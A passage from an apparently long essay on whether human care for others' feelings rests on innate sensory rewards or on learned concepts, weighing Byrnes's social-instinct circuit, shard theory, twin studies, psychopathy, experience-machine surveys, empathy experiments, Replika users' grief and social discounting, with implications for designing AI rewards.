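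Byrnes uses newly hatched geese to show how this could work. During a critical period about 13 to 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object and follows it from then on. The object is nearly always its mother, but it can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector responds to anything roughly mother-like. Whenever it fires, a second circuit learns to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. This learning stops permanently when the critical period ends, and the second circuit then recognises the particular object the gosling fixed on. Its output travels along a genetically determined pathway, so innate circuits can use it to produce reward. The genes don't have to specify where the gosling's brain will store its picture of its mother. Byrnes presents this as an exercise in designing such circuits, not as an established account of imprinting.

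Byrnes describes the human version in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), which later became a preprint of the same name (2026). This version begins with innate detectors in the brainstem that respond to faces, voices, touch and the way people walk. Any of them can switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species). The detectors are crude and make mistakes, much as an innate spider detector would respond to some centipedes and miss a motionless spider.

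The next component is what Byrnes calls a short-term predictor. It receives activity from the world model and learns to predict when the flag will come on. Because thoughts of a friend are active whenever the friend is in the room, the predictor learns to respond to them. Its output can then switch on the flag by itself, so thinking of the friend has some of the same effects as seeing her. In the notation used earlier, where *s* stands for sense data and *z* for the latent variables of the world model, reward has changed from *f*(*s*) to *f*(*s*, *p*(*z*)), where *p* is the predictor. Reward therefore no longer depends on the senses alone, although they supplied all of the training signal for *p*.

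A predictor like this could easily learn the wrong thing. Byrnes imagines someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the floor. If the brain connected its alarm to whatever the person was thinking about, the person would become afraid of Taylor Swift. Byrnes proposes that the spider detector also shifts the person's attention to the spider, and that the predictor learns only after this shift. While the person is imagining or remembering things, the predictor still responds but doesn't change.

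So far the circuit can detect that someone is thinking about a person, but not how that person feels. Byrnes's account of how it could do so relies on people using many of the same concepts for their own feelings and for other people's. Normally the brain's model of bodily feeling has to fit the signals coming from the body. Byrnes suggests that when the flag comes on, the brain stops attending to those signals for a fraction of a second, so the model can settle on whatever feeling best fits the rest of the current thought, which is about the other person. Another predictor, which learned from the thinker's own feelings, then responds to that feeling. Because the flag is on, innate circuits can treat the result as information about somebody else.

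Suppose Zoe is a tyrannical boss. One predictor has learned that meetings with Zoe are stressful and reacts when she approaches. A separate predictor responds to the concept of stress, so it reacts when Zoe seems stressed, no matter how the meeting is going for her employee. Byrnes thinks an association between Zoe and stress is enough for this, without anyone having to imagine being Zoe. He also thinks the method works only for feelings. If someone imagines Zoe looking at a saxophone, no innate circuit can use the information, because none is connected to saxophones.

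The final step turns the apparent feeling into a reward. Byrnes draws this as a diagram, but a simple formula conveys the main idea:

reward = *a* × *k* × *e*

Here *e* is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, *k* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *a* is the brief rise in bodily arousal that comes with noticing someone important. Suppose a neighbour and a boss both count as friends (*k* = 0.5) and both look miserable (*e* = −1). If *a* is 1 for the neighbour and 3 for the boss, their misery produces rewards of −0.5 and −1.5. A miserable rival with *k* = −0.5 and *a* = 1 produces a reward of +0.5, which is schadenfreude. Experience can change *k*, for example when someone feeds a hungry person.

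### Why it matters where the brain generalises

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses another spider example to explain what the predictors are for. Genes can specify a circuit that punishes the sight of a big spider. They can't directly specify one that punishes knowing that a spider is somewhere behind the sofa, though that is dangerous too. The only clue connecting the two situations is that they involve many of the same concepts, so the brain has to generalise from one to the other.

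Suppose the brain generalises only in its estimates of value, downstream of the reward circuit. Someone who has learned that visible spiders are bad will at first expect a hidden one to be bad too. But no punishment arrives while the spider is out of sight, so the brain corrects its estimate, and the person soon learns to deal with any spider by closing their eyes. If the brain instead generalises inside the reward circuit, the thought of the hidden spider produces a real punishment each time. This confirms the estimate, so the person goes on treating hidden spiders as bad.

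If the example is the friend who moved abroad instead of the spider, the difference is whether care fades, as in the earlier calculation, or lasts.

A weakness of this explanation is that it depends on the predictor learning only while attention is on the senses. If the predictor kept learning during the friend's absence, it would stop responding to thoughts that no longer came with a face or a voice, and the care would still fade.

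The same distinction clarifies Byrnes's dispute with Millidge over whether empathy arises by default. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Millidge argues that a brain uses overlapping concepts for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" because storing separate ones would waste a great deal of space and experience. Byrnes accepts in *Against empathy-by-default* that this overlap is permanent, but he thinks the spread of value is temporary because it happens after the reward circuit. His own theory uses the same overlap inside the reward circuit, where he thinks it can survive.

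Millidge points to how widespread empathy is among animals. Rats will refuse to press a lever for food if doing so gives another rat a painful shock, and people empathise more with species that are more closely related to us. Both findings fit the idea that empathy depends on similarity, but they also fit an innate circuit, shared by many mammals, that responds most strongly to creatures that look and sound like their own kind. Neither shows what keeps the concern from being unlearned, which is what Byrnes's objection is about.

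### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

*Social drives 1* sorts the rewards from this circuit into four groups, by whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you. The two groups involving enemies make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights. The two involving friends matter more for the argument from human care.

Sympathy Reward is the pleasure people get when a friend, or someone they admire, seems happy, and the displeasure they get when that person seems to suffer. It should lead people to try to relieve a friend's suffering, but also to look away from it, because either response ends the displeasure. Coming to see the sufferer as less than a person ends it too. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep looking than that they look away. Sympathy Reward would also give someone a reason to slip an antidepressant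 into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes.

Approval Reward is the pleasure people get when a friend or someone they admire seems to feel good about them, and the displeasure they get when that person seems to think badly of them. Byrnes doesn't think it needs its own circuit. The compassion circuit fires most strongly when somebody turns to face you, catches your eye or says hello, and at those moments they are usually thinking about you. So a circuit that rewards other people's pleasure also rewards their pleasure in you. Approval Reward should lead people to seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of people they admire. Imagining approval is also slightly rewarding, so it should influence people somewhat even when they are sure nobody will find out what they did. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually outweighs the temptation to drug an unhappy friend, and is partly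 why people don't always look away from suffering.

Neither reward fully explains why a parent would turn down a forged letter from a missing child. Sympathy Reward depends on how well the parent thinks the child is doing, so a parent who believed the letter would get the reward. To explain the refusal, Byrnes needs something like Turner's account, in which reward has strengthened the thought of the child being happy and the parent now judges plans by that thought. The parent might also refuse because people would think badly of anyone who accepted. Whether a person comes to care about the fact rather than the appearance therefore still depends on credit assignment, even when the reward responds to latent concepts.

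### What neuroscience supports

Byrnes is less confident in the later parts of his theory. He describes the general picture of learned concepts and innate drives, along with the detectors and the predictors, as "rock-solid in my mind". He feels "pretty good" about the roles of attention and the brief readout of feelings. He calls the compassion circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best".

Animal research supports the idea that small groups of innate neurons can control complicated drives. One group in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, becomes active when an animal is underfed. It makes the animal hungry, makes food rewarding, and reduces growth, fertility and sensitivity to pain. Other groups there control social reactions in rodents. There is also good evidence for a fast arousal system of the kind the theory needs, centred on the locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000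 neurons in the brainstem.

The parts specific to compassion have much less support. Nobody has found the neurons that switch on when a person thinks of another person, or the ones that represent friend and enemy. Byrnes guesses that the first group is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, because many cell groups there are involved in social behaviour. He isn't sure how the brain would briefly disconnect its model of feeling from the body, but says the chemicals acetylcholine and perhaps serotonin might be involved. As a test, he proposes locating an innate face detector, finding which neurons it sends signals to, and studying those one by one.

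Behavioural experiments on rats don't settle the question. In a 2014 experiment that Byrnes cites, rats freed other rats from a restraint, but only those they were on friendly terms with. This looks like compassion that depends on whether the other rat is a friend or an enemy, but Byrnes points out that rats may simply find hearing another rat's happy squeak rewarding. That would be an ordinary sensory reward of the kind Turner has in mind.

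Most of the remaining support comes from everyday experience and from elimination. Byrnes writes that he can't think of any other way to build most social instincts, which makes the theory worth investigating but isn't much evidence that it's true. The theory also has several adjustable parts, and Byrnes has already adjusted one. He used to think that people want approval from those they admire, and now thinks they want it from people when interacting with them feels important. The new version may be better, but because the theory can be fitted to so much of social life after the fact, it needs to predict something surprising, and its most direct predictions are about neurons that nobody has found.

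### The objection from heritability

In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory treats the mind too much like a blank slate, with a few crude innate rewards and everything else learned from experience. He said research on twins shows that genes influence people's values much more than the theory allows.

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers use the comparison to estimate a trait's heritability, which is the proportion of the differences between people in a given population that is associated with genetic differences. If the trait's correlation is *r*ᵢ between identical twins and *r*ᶠ between fraternal twins, the simplest estimate of heritability is 2(*r*ᵢ − *r*ᶠ), and the corresponding estimate for the effect of growing up in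 the same home is 2*r*ᶠ − *r*ᵢ. For correlations of 0.5 and 0.25, the estimates are 0.5 for heritability and zero for the shared home.

Miller cited a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits, with data from more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same home usually made very little difference. According to Miller, political values are about 40 percent heritable, and researchers have also found genetic influence on moral intuitions and helpfulness. He argued that if genes affected traits only before birth and experience shaped them afterwards, heritability should fall with age. Instead it often rises, and for intelligence it goes from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood.

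Pope replied that shard theory doesn't predict low heritability. People's reward circuits can differ from birth, and they go on shaping people throughout life. A newly initialised AI system acts at random, and its behaviour reflects its reward function only after a good deal of training. Byrnes made the same point with an imaginary woman, Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her. As a sheltered child she never hears any, but by adulthood she has met more people and read more, and has probably come across some. On this view, heritability rises with age because people need time to find the ways of living that their rewards favour.

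Miller also objected to Turner's argument about genes and concepts. Miller argued that genes build hands and immune systems through processes nobody fully understands, so our failure to imagine how they could produce a fear of death is no evidence that they can't. Turner answered that natural selection has obviously made animals good at avoiding death. Miller's example of jumping spiders, which have extra eyes that detect predators behind them, shows this. But Turner doubts that genes can specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, someone is thinking about death.

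The replies seem right to me on one point about heritability. A heritable difference in kindness could come from a circuit that responds to smiles or from one that responds to thoughts of a friend, and twin studies can't distinguish between the two.

Twin studies can't detect the effect of anything that every family in the study provides. Nearly all the twins grew up among people who cared for them. If such a childhood were essential for learning to care about others, it would still contribute nothing to the differences among the twins.

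### Psychopathy

Some people understand others well but care very little about them. In children, psychologists measure callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of guilt and little concern for other people's feelings. Essi Viding and colleagues, in *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005), used teachers' ratings of several thousand pairs of British twins. Among children with unusually high scores, genes accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between them and the average child, and the shared home accounted for hardly any of it.

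Adults with psychopathy often have ordinary senses and an ordinary grasp of what other people think and feel. If these were enough, together with the usual pleasures and pains and a normal upbringing, such people should care about others as much as anyone does. That they care less suggests that care also needs an innate ingredient that varies between people. Byrnes suspects that this ingredient is arousal. In the formula above, a value of *a* close to zero removes both sympathy and the desire for approval but leaves hunger unchanged. He thinks this would explain why some psychopaths readily seek pity, which most people find humiliating.

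Millidge doubts that psychopathy is such clear evidence. Psychopaths also tend to have blunted emotions, poor self-control and a taste for dangerous risks, so they differ from other people in much more than their concern for others. Blunted emotions might also affect Byrnes's circuit, because it learns to recognise other people's feelings from one's own.

Psychopathy doesn't show that people with it lack a reward that responds to concepts, either. Shard theory predicts that children born with only a weak reward for seeing people smile would form weak friendship shards and grow up caring little about others. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to study people who respond normally to a friend's face but get no reward from merely thinking of the friend. On Turner's account, such people could form lasting attachments, while Byrnes's account predicts that their care would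 fade whenever the friend went away.

### The best of a thousand people

Pope sees the differences between people as good news for AI designers. To the objection that humans are a poor model for alignment because many of them treat weaker creatures, such as animals, badly, he replied that designers don't have to copy the average person. They could study whatever makes some people care much more than others and then strengthen it, just as cargo planes use the principles that keep birds in the air to lift loads no bird could.

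Pope considers the most caring person out of 1,000. Choosing this person takes only about 10 bits of selection, because each bit halves the number of candidates and log₂ 1,000 is about 10. Pope argues that if the processes that produce care had already reached their limit, people would hardly differ in how much they care.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show how far the process can go. If care followed a bell curve, the best of 1,000 people would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The best of a million, which takes 20 bits, would be only about 4.9 above it, so the second ten bits add roughly half as much as the first ten. People also differ in height, but that doesn't mean someone could grow to five metres. Care is also hard to measure, and picking the person who seems most caring out of 1,000 partly selects for skill at seeming caring. Pope's argument works best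 as a reason to find out what causes the differences, which is how he uses it.

### If Byrnes is right

Turner and Byrnes agree more than their conclusions suggest. Turner has said that he knows of no disagreement between them about neuroscience, and in his reply to Miller, Pope cited Byrnes's predictors as a way for genes to point to parts of the learned world model. But once shard theorists accept that genes can do this, they can't easily keep the premise that human rewards come only from the senses.

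Humans would then be evidence that a suitably designed reward can make a learner care about things it only infers, but not that every reward computed from the senses will do so. Rewarding an AI for smiles on a camera would leave out the parts that, on Byrnes's account, make human care last: a predictor that recognises thoughts of people, a rule that stops the predictor from learning while those people are away, and a way to read their feelings.

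Designers who did include these parts could also change them. They could fix the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend", so that the AI never took pleasure in anyone's suffering. But Byrnes thinks an AI that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it in people, because the circuit relies on feelings the learner has had itself to recognise the feelings of others. He suspects that designers may have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training.

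## A friend's inner life

Someone who wants a friend to be happy and someone who merely enjoys her smile will behave alike most of the time. They should differ only when the smile doesn't match the feeling, for example when the friend is miserable and hides it well. Few experiments create this situation. Researchers have more often asked whether people would accept a pleasant illusion in their own lives. Those studies are less directly relevant to friendship, though the illusion usually includes friends.

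### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a device that stimulates the brain of a person floating in a tank, giving them the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. The person chooses the experiences in advance and, once inside, believes they are real. Nozick expected people to refuse a life in the machine, and took this as a sign that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

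In 1989 Nozick added an example that comes closer to the question about friends. A parent's grown-up daughter is happy with a husband who seems faithful and children who seem loving. She never finds out that her husband has secret affairs and her children detest her. Few people would want this life for a daughter. Nozick's explanation is that she is happy because she believes her family loves her, but she wants their love rather than the belief that she has it.

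Most people refuse the experience machine as Nozick first described it. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) put the original scenario to 79 students, and 66 of them (84 percent) preferred reality. But they may have been attached to the lives they already had. *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (de Brigard, 2010) tested for this by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. Each version of the question went to 24 students. 87 percent chose to stay in the machine when real life meant a maximum-security prison, and half chose to stay when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

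De Brigard attributes people's refusal of Nozick's machine to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. If this is right, their refusal is no evidence that they value contact with reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still defends this view and adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tried to remove status quo bias from the question. In his final version, a stranger named Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences happened inside. When asked which life would now be best for Boris, only 45.5 percent of participants chose reality, about 40 points fewer than in the original scenario. Weijers attributes 16 points of the drop to removing other distractions from Nozick's wording, 12 to asking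 about a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality. Even if the last two changes both worked by reducing status quo bias, the bias would account for only 24 points, and subtracting those from the original 84 percent would still leave a majority for reality.

Boris also had much more fun in the machine than outside it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 participants chose the real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked participants to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A bigger limitation is that Boris lost no happiness by living in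 reality in this version, so anyone who cared even slightly about reality would choose it.

The encyclopedia also describes a 2018 experiment in which Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the machine with a pill. The machine was favoured by 29 percent of people and the pill by 53 percent. A pill changes how someone feels but leaves them among real people and events. Many participants may therefore have objected less to artificial pleasure than to losing touch with everything outside the tank.

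Together, the studies suggest that most people care somewhat about reality even when they would never notice its absence, but that about half of them would give it up for a large enough gain in pleasure.

### When the illusion includes friends

These researchers wanted to know what makes a life good for the person living it, so several told participants to ignore the effects on family and friends. Some participants considered them anyway. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* tested whether philosophers judge such cases more reliably than other people. One philosopher in the study answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son", and another objected that their girlfriend would be sad.

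In the debate about well-being, such answers count as failures to follow the rules, but for the question about friends they are more useful than the percentages. Inside the machine, the second philosopher would have seemed to have a contented girlfriend and would never have learned that the real one was sad. The philosopher was therefore giving weight to a feeling they would never perceive. The evidence is only a few words on a survey form, and the philosopher may have been thinking of the duty to a partner rather than of her sadness, but someone interested only in appearances would not have raised the objection.

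In a later study, Weijers varied what happens to the friends. He told 140 American adults that the machine would supply improved versions of all their favourite people, and 42 percent thought they should enter. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and could never be contacted again, and 68 percent thought they should enter. Weijers concludes that reality loses about half its value when existing relationships are gone.

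However, the result fits two explanations. People may want to be with their actual friends and settle for imitations once those friends are out of reach. Or they may only want to feel that they have company, which reality offers in the first version of the story but not in the second. The 58 percent who turned down the improved friends in the first version are better evidence that people want the real ones, though some may just have disliked the idea of the machine.

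### Real and pretended pain

An experiment on pain separated what a person shows from what an observer believes the person feels. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed 43 people two-second videos while scanning their brains (*Neural dynamics between anterior insular cortex and right supramarginal gyrus*). In some videos, a needle seemed to pierce someone's cheek and the person grimaced. In others, the needle had a protective cap on, and the researchers told viewers that the person was pretending to be hurt. In fact, everyone in the videos was acting, and the needle slid back into the syringe. The researchers had tested the videos beforehand to find actors whose grimaces looked equally painful in both situations.

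After each video, viewers rated how much pain the person had expressed, how much the person had actually felt, and how unpleasant the video was to watch. The ratings of expressed pain were only slightly higher when the pain was supposedly real. The ratings of felt pain were far higher, as expected if viewers believed what they were told, and watching was also much more unpleasant. When viewers thought the pain was real, those who rated the felt pain higher also tended to find the video more unpleasant (a correlation of 0.69). When they thought it was pretended, the correlation was 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance.

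In the scans, two regions that respond when people are in pain themselves, the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, were also more active when viewers thought the other person's pain was real. In the insula, the size of this increase correlated with how unpleasant viewers found the videos, but not with their ratings of the other person's face. Both regions responded to pretended pain too, so a grimace has some effect even on someone who knows it is fake.

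Nobody in the videos was in pain, so the viewers' discomfort depended on what they believed. Similarly, the kidnap victim in Turner's lollipop example would learn from a taste that wasn't there. The experiment has weaknesses as evidence about care. Viewers could see the cap on the needle, and a label before each set of videos reminded them which kind was coming, so they could guess how they were supposed to respond. The researchers had also asked them to recreate the other person's feelings as vividly as possible. A viewer who feels bad may also want the video to stop more than they want the person to be well.

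A plastic cap and a single word were enough to remove much of the viewers' discomfort, which suggests that sympathy can fade quickly. We would expect this if sympathy depends on a belief about someone's feelings, because it should then fade as soon as the belief does.

Sympathy can also fail when a person is in pain but hides it. *Unveiling the Truth in Pain* compared observers' responses to authentic and suppressed expressions of pain. The authentic expressions produced more activity in several brain regions, including the insula, possibly because a suppressed expression gives observers too little information. Observers could still care about the feelings behind a face, since even someone devoted to a friend has to learn what the friend feels from outward signs, and can miss the pain if the friend hides them.

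Most research on social rewards can't help with this question, because it doesn't separate the visible sign of a feeling from the feeling itself. *Defining Social Reward*, by Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues, reviewed 384 experiments on people and animals that used the term "social reward". The human studies relied heavily on visual stimuli, such as pictures of smiling faces. A person who likes smiles and a person who likes others to be happy would both find such a picture rewarding.

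### Learning to benefit someone else

Other experiments remove the smile. Lockwood, Apps and colleagues (2016), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy*, asked people to choose repeatedly between symbols that differed in how likely they were to produce a reward. The reward went to the participant on some trials, to another person on others, and to nobody on the rest. People learned which symbols were best for the other person, but more slowly than for themselves. Those who scored higher on empathy learned faster for others.

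During this learning, part of the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, signalled a prediction error for the other person's reward. The region drove learning only when participants were choosing for another person. Although people sometimes learn more slowly for others than for themselves, they learn particularly well when their choices can spare another person physical harm.

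*Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* tested whether a nearby region is necessary for this kind of learning. The study compared 28 adults with damage to the region, 21 with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 124 with no damage. In the control condition, points appeared on the screen but earned nothing for anyone. Compared with both other groups, the patients with damage to the region were less accurate when choosing for another person than when nobody benefited, and they learned less from outcomes that were better than expected.

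The comparison with worthless points matters because the learner gets nothing in either case. Points for another person can motivate the learner only if the learner believes that person will benefit, which the learner infers from the instructions. The experiments therefore support the claim that human reinforcement learning can work with an outcome the learner never experiences.

These results are much weaker evidence that people care how the other person feels. The participants learned to earn rewards for someone, and may never have thought about whether the money would make that person happy. They may also have wanted to look helpful to the researchers, or to see themselves as helpful. A version of the experiment in which the reward made one recipient happy and another miserable would distinguish wanting to be generous from wanting someone to be happy.

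Research on monkeys hints at what happens after such a lesson is learned. *Anterior cingulate cortex* (Lockwood, O'Nell and Apps, 2020) discusses an experiment in which Basile and colleagues removed this region from monkeys' brains. The monkeys could no longer learn which actions benefited others, but they still performed the helpful actions they had learned before. Established care may therefore no longer need the process that created it. However, the experiment doesn't show that such habits would survive extinction in a healthy brain, because a monkey that can't learn that an action helps may also be unable to learn that it no longer brings a reward.

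### Why not just fool yourself?

Turner argues that people don't settle for appearances, such as daydreams about friends, because they judge a plan by what they value now. Turner compares fooling yourself to a plan in which you get shot while wrongly believing you have solved all the world's problems. The belief would be delightful, but almost nobody who cares about those problems would find the plan appealing.

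People do care about their own peace of mind as well, and a small calculation shows what this changes. Let *p* be the chance that a friend is happy, and *b* the chance that you will believe she has. Let *a* be how much you care about her happiness, and *c* how much you care about your own peace of mind. The value of a plan is then

*a* × *p* + *c* × *b*

Suppose *p* and *b* both start at 0.3. Visiting her would raise both to 0.6. Taking a drug that makes you think she is fine would leave *p* at 0.3 but raise *b* to 0.95. The visit is worth 0.6*a* + 0.6*c* and the drug 0.3*a* + 0.95*c*, so you will visit if *a*, how much you care about your friend, is more than about 1.17 times *c*, how much you care about your own peace of mind.

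The parent of the missing child faces a different choice, because the forged letter doesn't replace anything that would help the child. It raises only *b*, so in this calculation anyone who values peace of mind at all should accept it. A parent who refuses must have another reason. They may expect to stop searching if they believe the letter, which would be bad for the child, or they may want their beliefs about the child to be true, as Nozick thinks people do. Accepting comfort is therefore weak evidence against terminal care, unless it comes at the friend's expense, in which case the evidence is much stronger.

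Looking away from a friend's suffering often leaves the friend worse off, since someone who looks away is less likely to help. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes several ways people can avoid the discomfort of sympathy. They can turn their attention elsewhere, come to see the sufferer as unimportant or as an enemy, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is doing fine. The last is the kind of self-deception that Turner expects people to reject.

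Reinforcement can teach people to look away from a friend's suffering without their ever planning to deceive themselves. Someone glances at the friend, feels bad, glances elsewhere and feels better, and the relief makes the next glance away more likely. Turner doubts that an agent could look for ways to fool its own values without being reflective enough to see that this was a bad idea. His argument is convincing about plans that people examine, but it does little to rule out habits that form gradually through relief. Byrnes adds that anxiety sometimes forces attention back to the sufferer, so people don't always keep looking away.

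Reassurance is a more ambiguous case. A father whose daughter is travelling alone may want a message every night saying she is safe. He wants to feel calm if he would be content with messages she had written in advance, but if he would be horrified to discover this, he wants to know that she is safe, and the message is useful only as a sign. Many people probably want both, and the same father might say he would rather not hear about the dangerous parts until she is home. He would be choosing this ignorance knowingly, and it would not harm his daughter unless he could have helped her.

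A person who tells a white lie is usually trying to change how a friend really feels, even though the lie can look like a preference for appearances. Someone who praises a dull poem wants the poet to be pleased, and would not be satisfied if the poet only pretended to be. But the lie keeps the poet from knowing the truth. White lies are therefore good evidence that people care about another person's inner state, and they show that this care can conflict with wanting the person's happiness to be based on something real, as in Nozick's example of the deceived daughter.

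### Dolls, robots and chatbots

People can also feel concern for things that have no inner life. Byrnes gives the example of someone who worries about the suffering of teddy bears. Few adults believe that teddy bears suffer, so an adult who winces when a child tears one apart is probably responding to its face, much as viewers' brains responded to a grimace they knew was fake. The same could happen with a doll or robot that cries out when hit. In such cases, a sensory proxy for suffering produces the response even though the person doesn't believe that anything is suffering.

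Byrnes's other example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that LaMDA, a Google chatbot, was sentient, and who tried to help it. Byrnes thinks Lemoine was mistaken, but the mistake makes this case more informative than the teddy bear, because Lemoine's concern followed from a belief about an inner life. LaMDA's feelings were a model-dependent object, something that the carer knows only through their own world model and that may not exist. LaMDA's words were certainly a cue, since they were the only evidence Lemoine had, but he cared about the feelings he thought they revealed.

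Many more people have become attached to chatbots that companies sell as companions. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 101 users of Replika, an app that its makers advertise as "The AI companion who cares". The researchers recruited them from online forums about the app, so they were probably unusually devoted. They felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. In another study, users expected to mourn losing Replika more than losing any other technology the researchers asked about.

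In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, the company let users who had joined before February restore their old companions.

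De Freitas and colleagues compared forum posts from before and after the change and found reactions typical of losing a partner, including mourning and worse mental health. They propose that users grieved because the companion no longer seemed to be the same individual. People usually judge whether someone is the same person more by hidden traits, such as character, than by appearance. On this account, users were attached to a personality they had inferred from the messages. But the messages had changed too, so a user who missed only the old replies would have been just as upset.

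The grief doesn't show whether users believed that Replika had feelings. One survey question, for instance, was about how far they could count on it when things went wrong, which concerns what the companion did for them. Some users felt rejected, which suggests that they treated it as having an attitude towards them, at least in the moment, but people can feel snubbed by a machine and still know that it is one. A user would be like Lemoine if they feared that the companion was suffering under its new restrictions, but not if they only missed being flirted with. Researchers could find out which users cared about the companion's own good by asking whether they would pay to keep it running, and well treated, after they could no longer talk to it.

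## Absent people: distant strangers, the missing and the dead

People regularly do things for others who can give them nothing in return. They give to famine victims in countries they will never visit, and they tend the graves of relatives who can't thank them. A Replika user who paid to keep a companion running after their last conversation would also get nothing back.

Absent people differ in what contact we have had with them and what we can still expect. Someone who has moved away or gone missing once shared years of smiles and conversation with us, and may still write or come home. A stranger on another continent has never shared any, although a charity may send the donor a photograph or a letter of thanks. The dead leave as many memories as the missing do, but a mourner has no good news to wait for, and unless there is an afterlife, nothing can now make the dead person happier.

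Care for absent people has at least four possible explanations. Past reward may have made the concept of another person enough to motivate care on its own. If so, what people do for someone absent should depend on what they believe about that person, and a photograph or an audience should make little difference. People may instead care because they imagine scenes that trigger reward, in which case they should care more when they can picture the person vividly. If they want approval, they should be less generous in secret, though Byrnes's Approval Reward would give them some reward just for imagining approval. And if they are following norms they learned from others, their generosity should differ between societies and extend roughly as far as those norms do.

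### When someone goes away

In the earlier calculation, a person whose friend moved abroad lost most of their care for the friend unless thinking of the friend was itself rewarding. Real friendships often fade too. *Managing Relationship Decay* (Roberts and Dunbar, 2015) followed 30 British school leavers for 18 months. They came to feel less close to old friends unless they kept talking to them or doing things with them, but their closeness to relatives hardly changed.

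The calculation roughly predicts what happened to the friendships, but not to the family ties. Relatives have a longer history together, they hear news of one another from the rest of the family, and most societies teach people to keep caring about their family whatever happens. People can also feel less close to someone and still care about them. Someone may hardly think of an old school friend for years and still be upset to hear that she is ill.

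Prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs, allow a more controlled test. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects the selective nature of pair bonds* (2024), Pierce, Donaldson and colleagues measured dopamine while voles worked to reach either their partner or an unfamiliar vole. Dopamine rose more for the partner. After four weeks apart, this difference had almost vanished, even though the voles still seemed to recognise each other. An attachment's effect on the reward system can therefore fade within weeks of separation, at least in an animal that has no letters or photographs to maintain it.

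In humans, by contrast, care for someone can persist long after they go missing. In the 1970s, the psychologist Pauline Boss began studying the families of American airmen missing in the Vietnam War, work she describes in *Ambiguous Loss* (1999). Many of these families treated the missing man as part of the household for years, unable to mourn him or to stop hoping. Such families still get occasional rumours and false alarms, and responses trained by rare, unpredictable rewards are especially slow to extinguish. So although their care seems to have outlasted its rewards, the hope of news may help sustain it, as the person's company once did.

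### How much a distant person counts

Psychologists call the decline of generosity with distance social discounting. Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin introduced a way to measure it in *Social Discounting* (2006). Participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them, from their dearest friend or relative at number 1 to a mere acquaintance at number 100. They then chose repeatedly between some amount of money for themselves and $75 for the person at a given position. The amount at which they switched from keeping to giving showed what the other person's $75 was worth to them. These amounts fell along a hyperbola:

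*v* = *V*/(1 + *kN*)

Here *V* is the full value of the money, *N* is the other person's position on the list, and *v* is the amount the giver will give up. The constant *k*, unrelated to the *k* in Byrnes's formula, measures how steeply generosity falls. Locey, Jones and Rachlin (2011), in *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting*, give a value of 0.05 from an earlier experiment. If *V* is $75, someone with this *k* would give up about $71 for person 1, $50 for person 10, $21 for person 50 and $12.50 for person 100.

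Those choices were hypothetical, and people might be more generous with imaginary money. Locey and colleagues tested this on 40 students, half of whom knew that one of their choices would lead to a real payment. The value of *k* was 0.052 for imaginary money and 0.065 for real money, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The participant would still recognise person 100. For a stranger at position one million, the formula predicts a sacrifice of less than a fifth of a cent, but people often give much more. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* describes how 200 adults in seven countries used $10,000 each from two wealthy donors. On average, they spent over $6,400 on things that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity. Something other than closeness must affect how much people give, and the obvious candidate is how much the beneficiaries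 need it.

Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizability is not optional*, separated the two. They noticed that 40 of the 43 groups in comparable studies consisted of Americans, university students or both, so they adapted the task for villagers in Bangladesh and Indonesia and ran it with American students as well. Each participant named 20 people outside the household and ranked them by closeness. Participants then made their choices behind a screen, for stakes of up to about a day's wage, and the recipients never learned who had sent the money or rice. (In the experiment by Locey and colleagues, a note told the recipient who the giver was, so a generous choice could earn some gratitude.)

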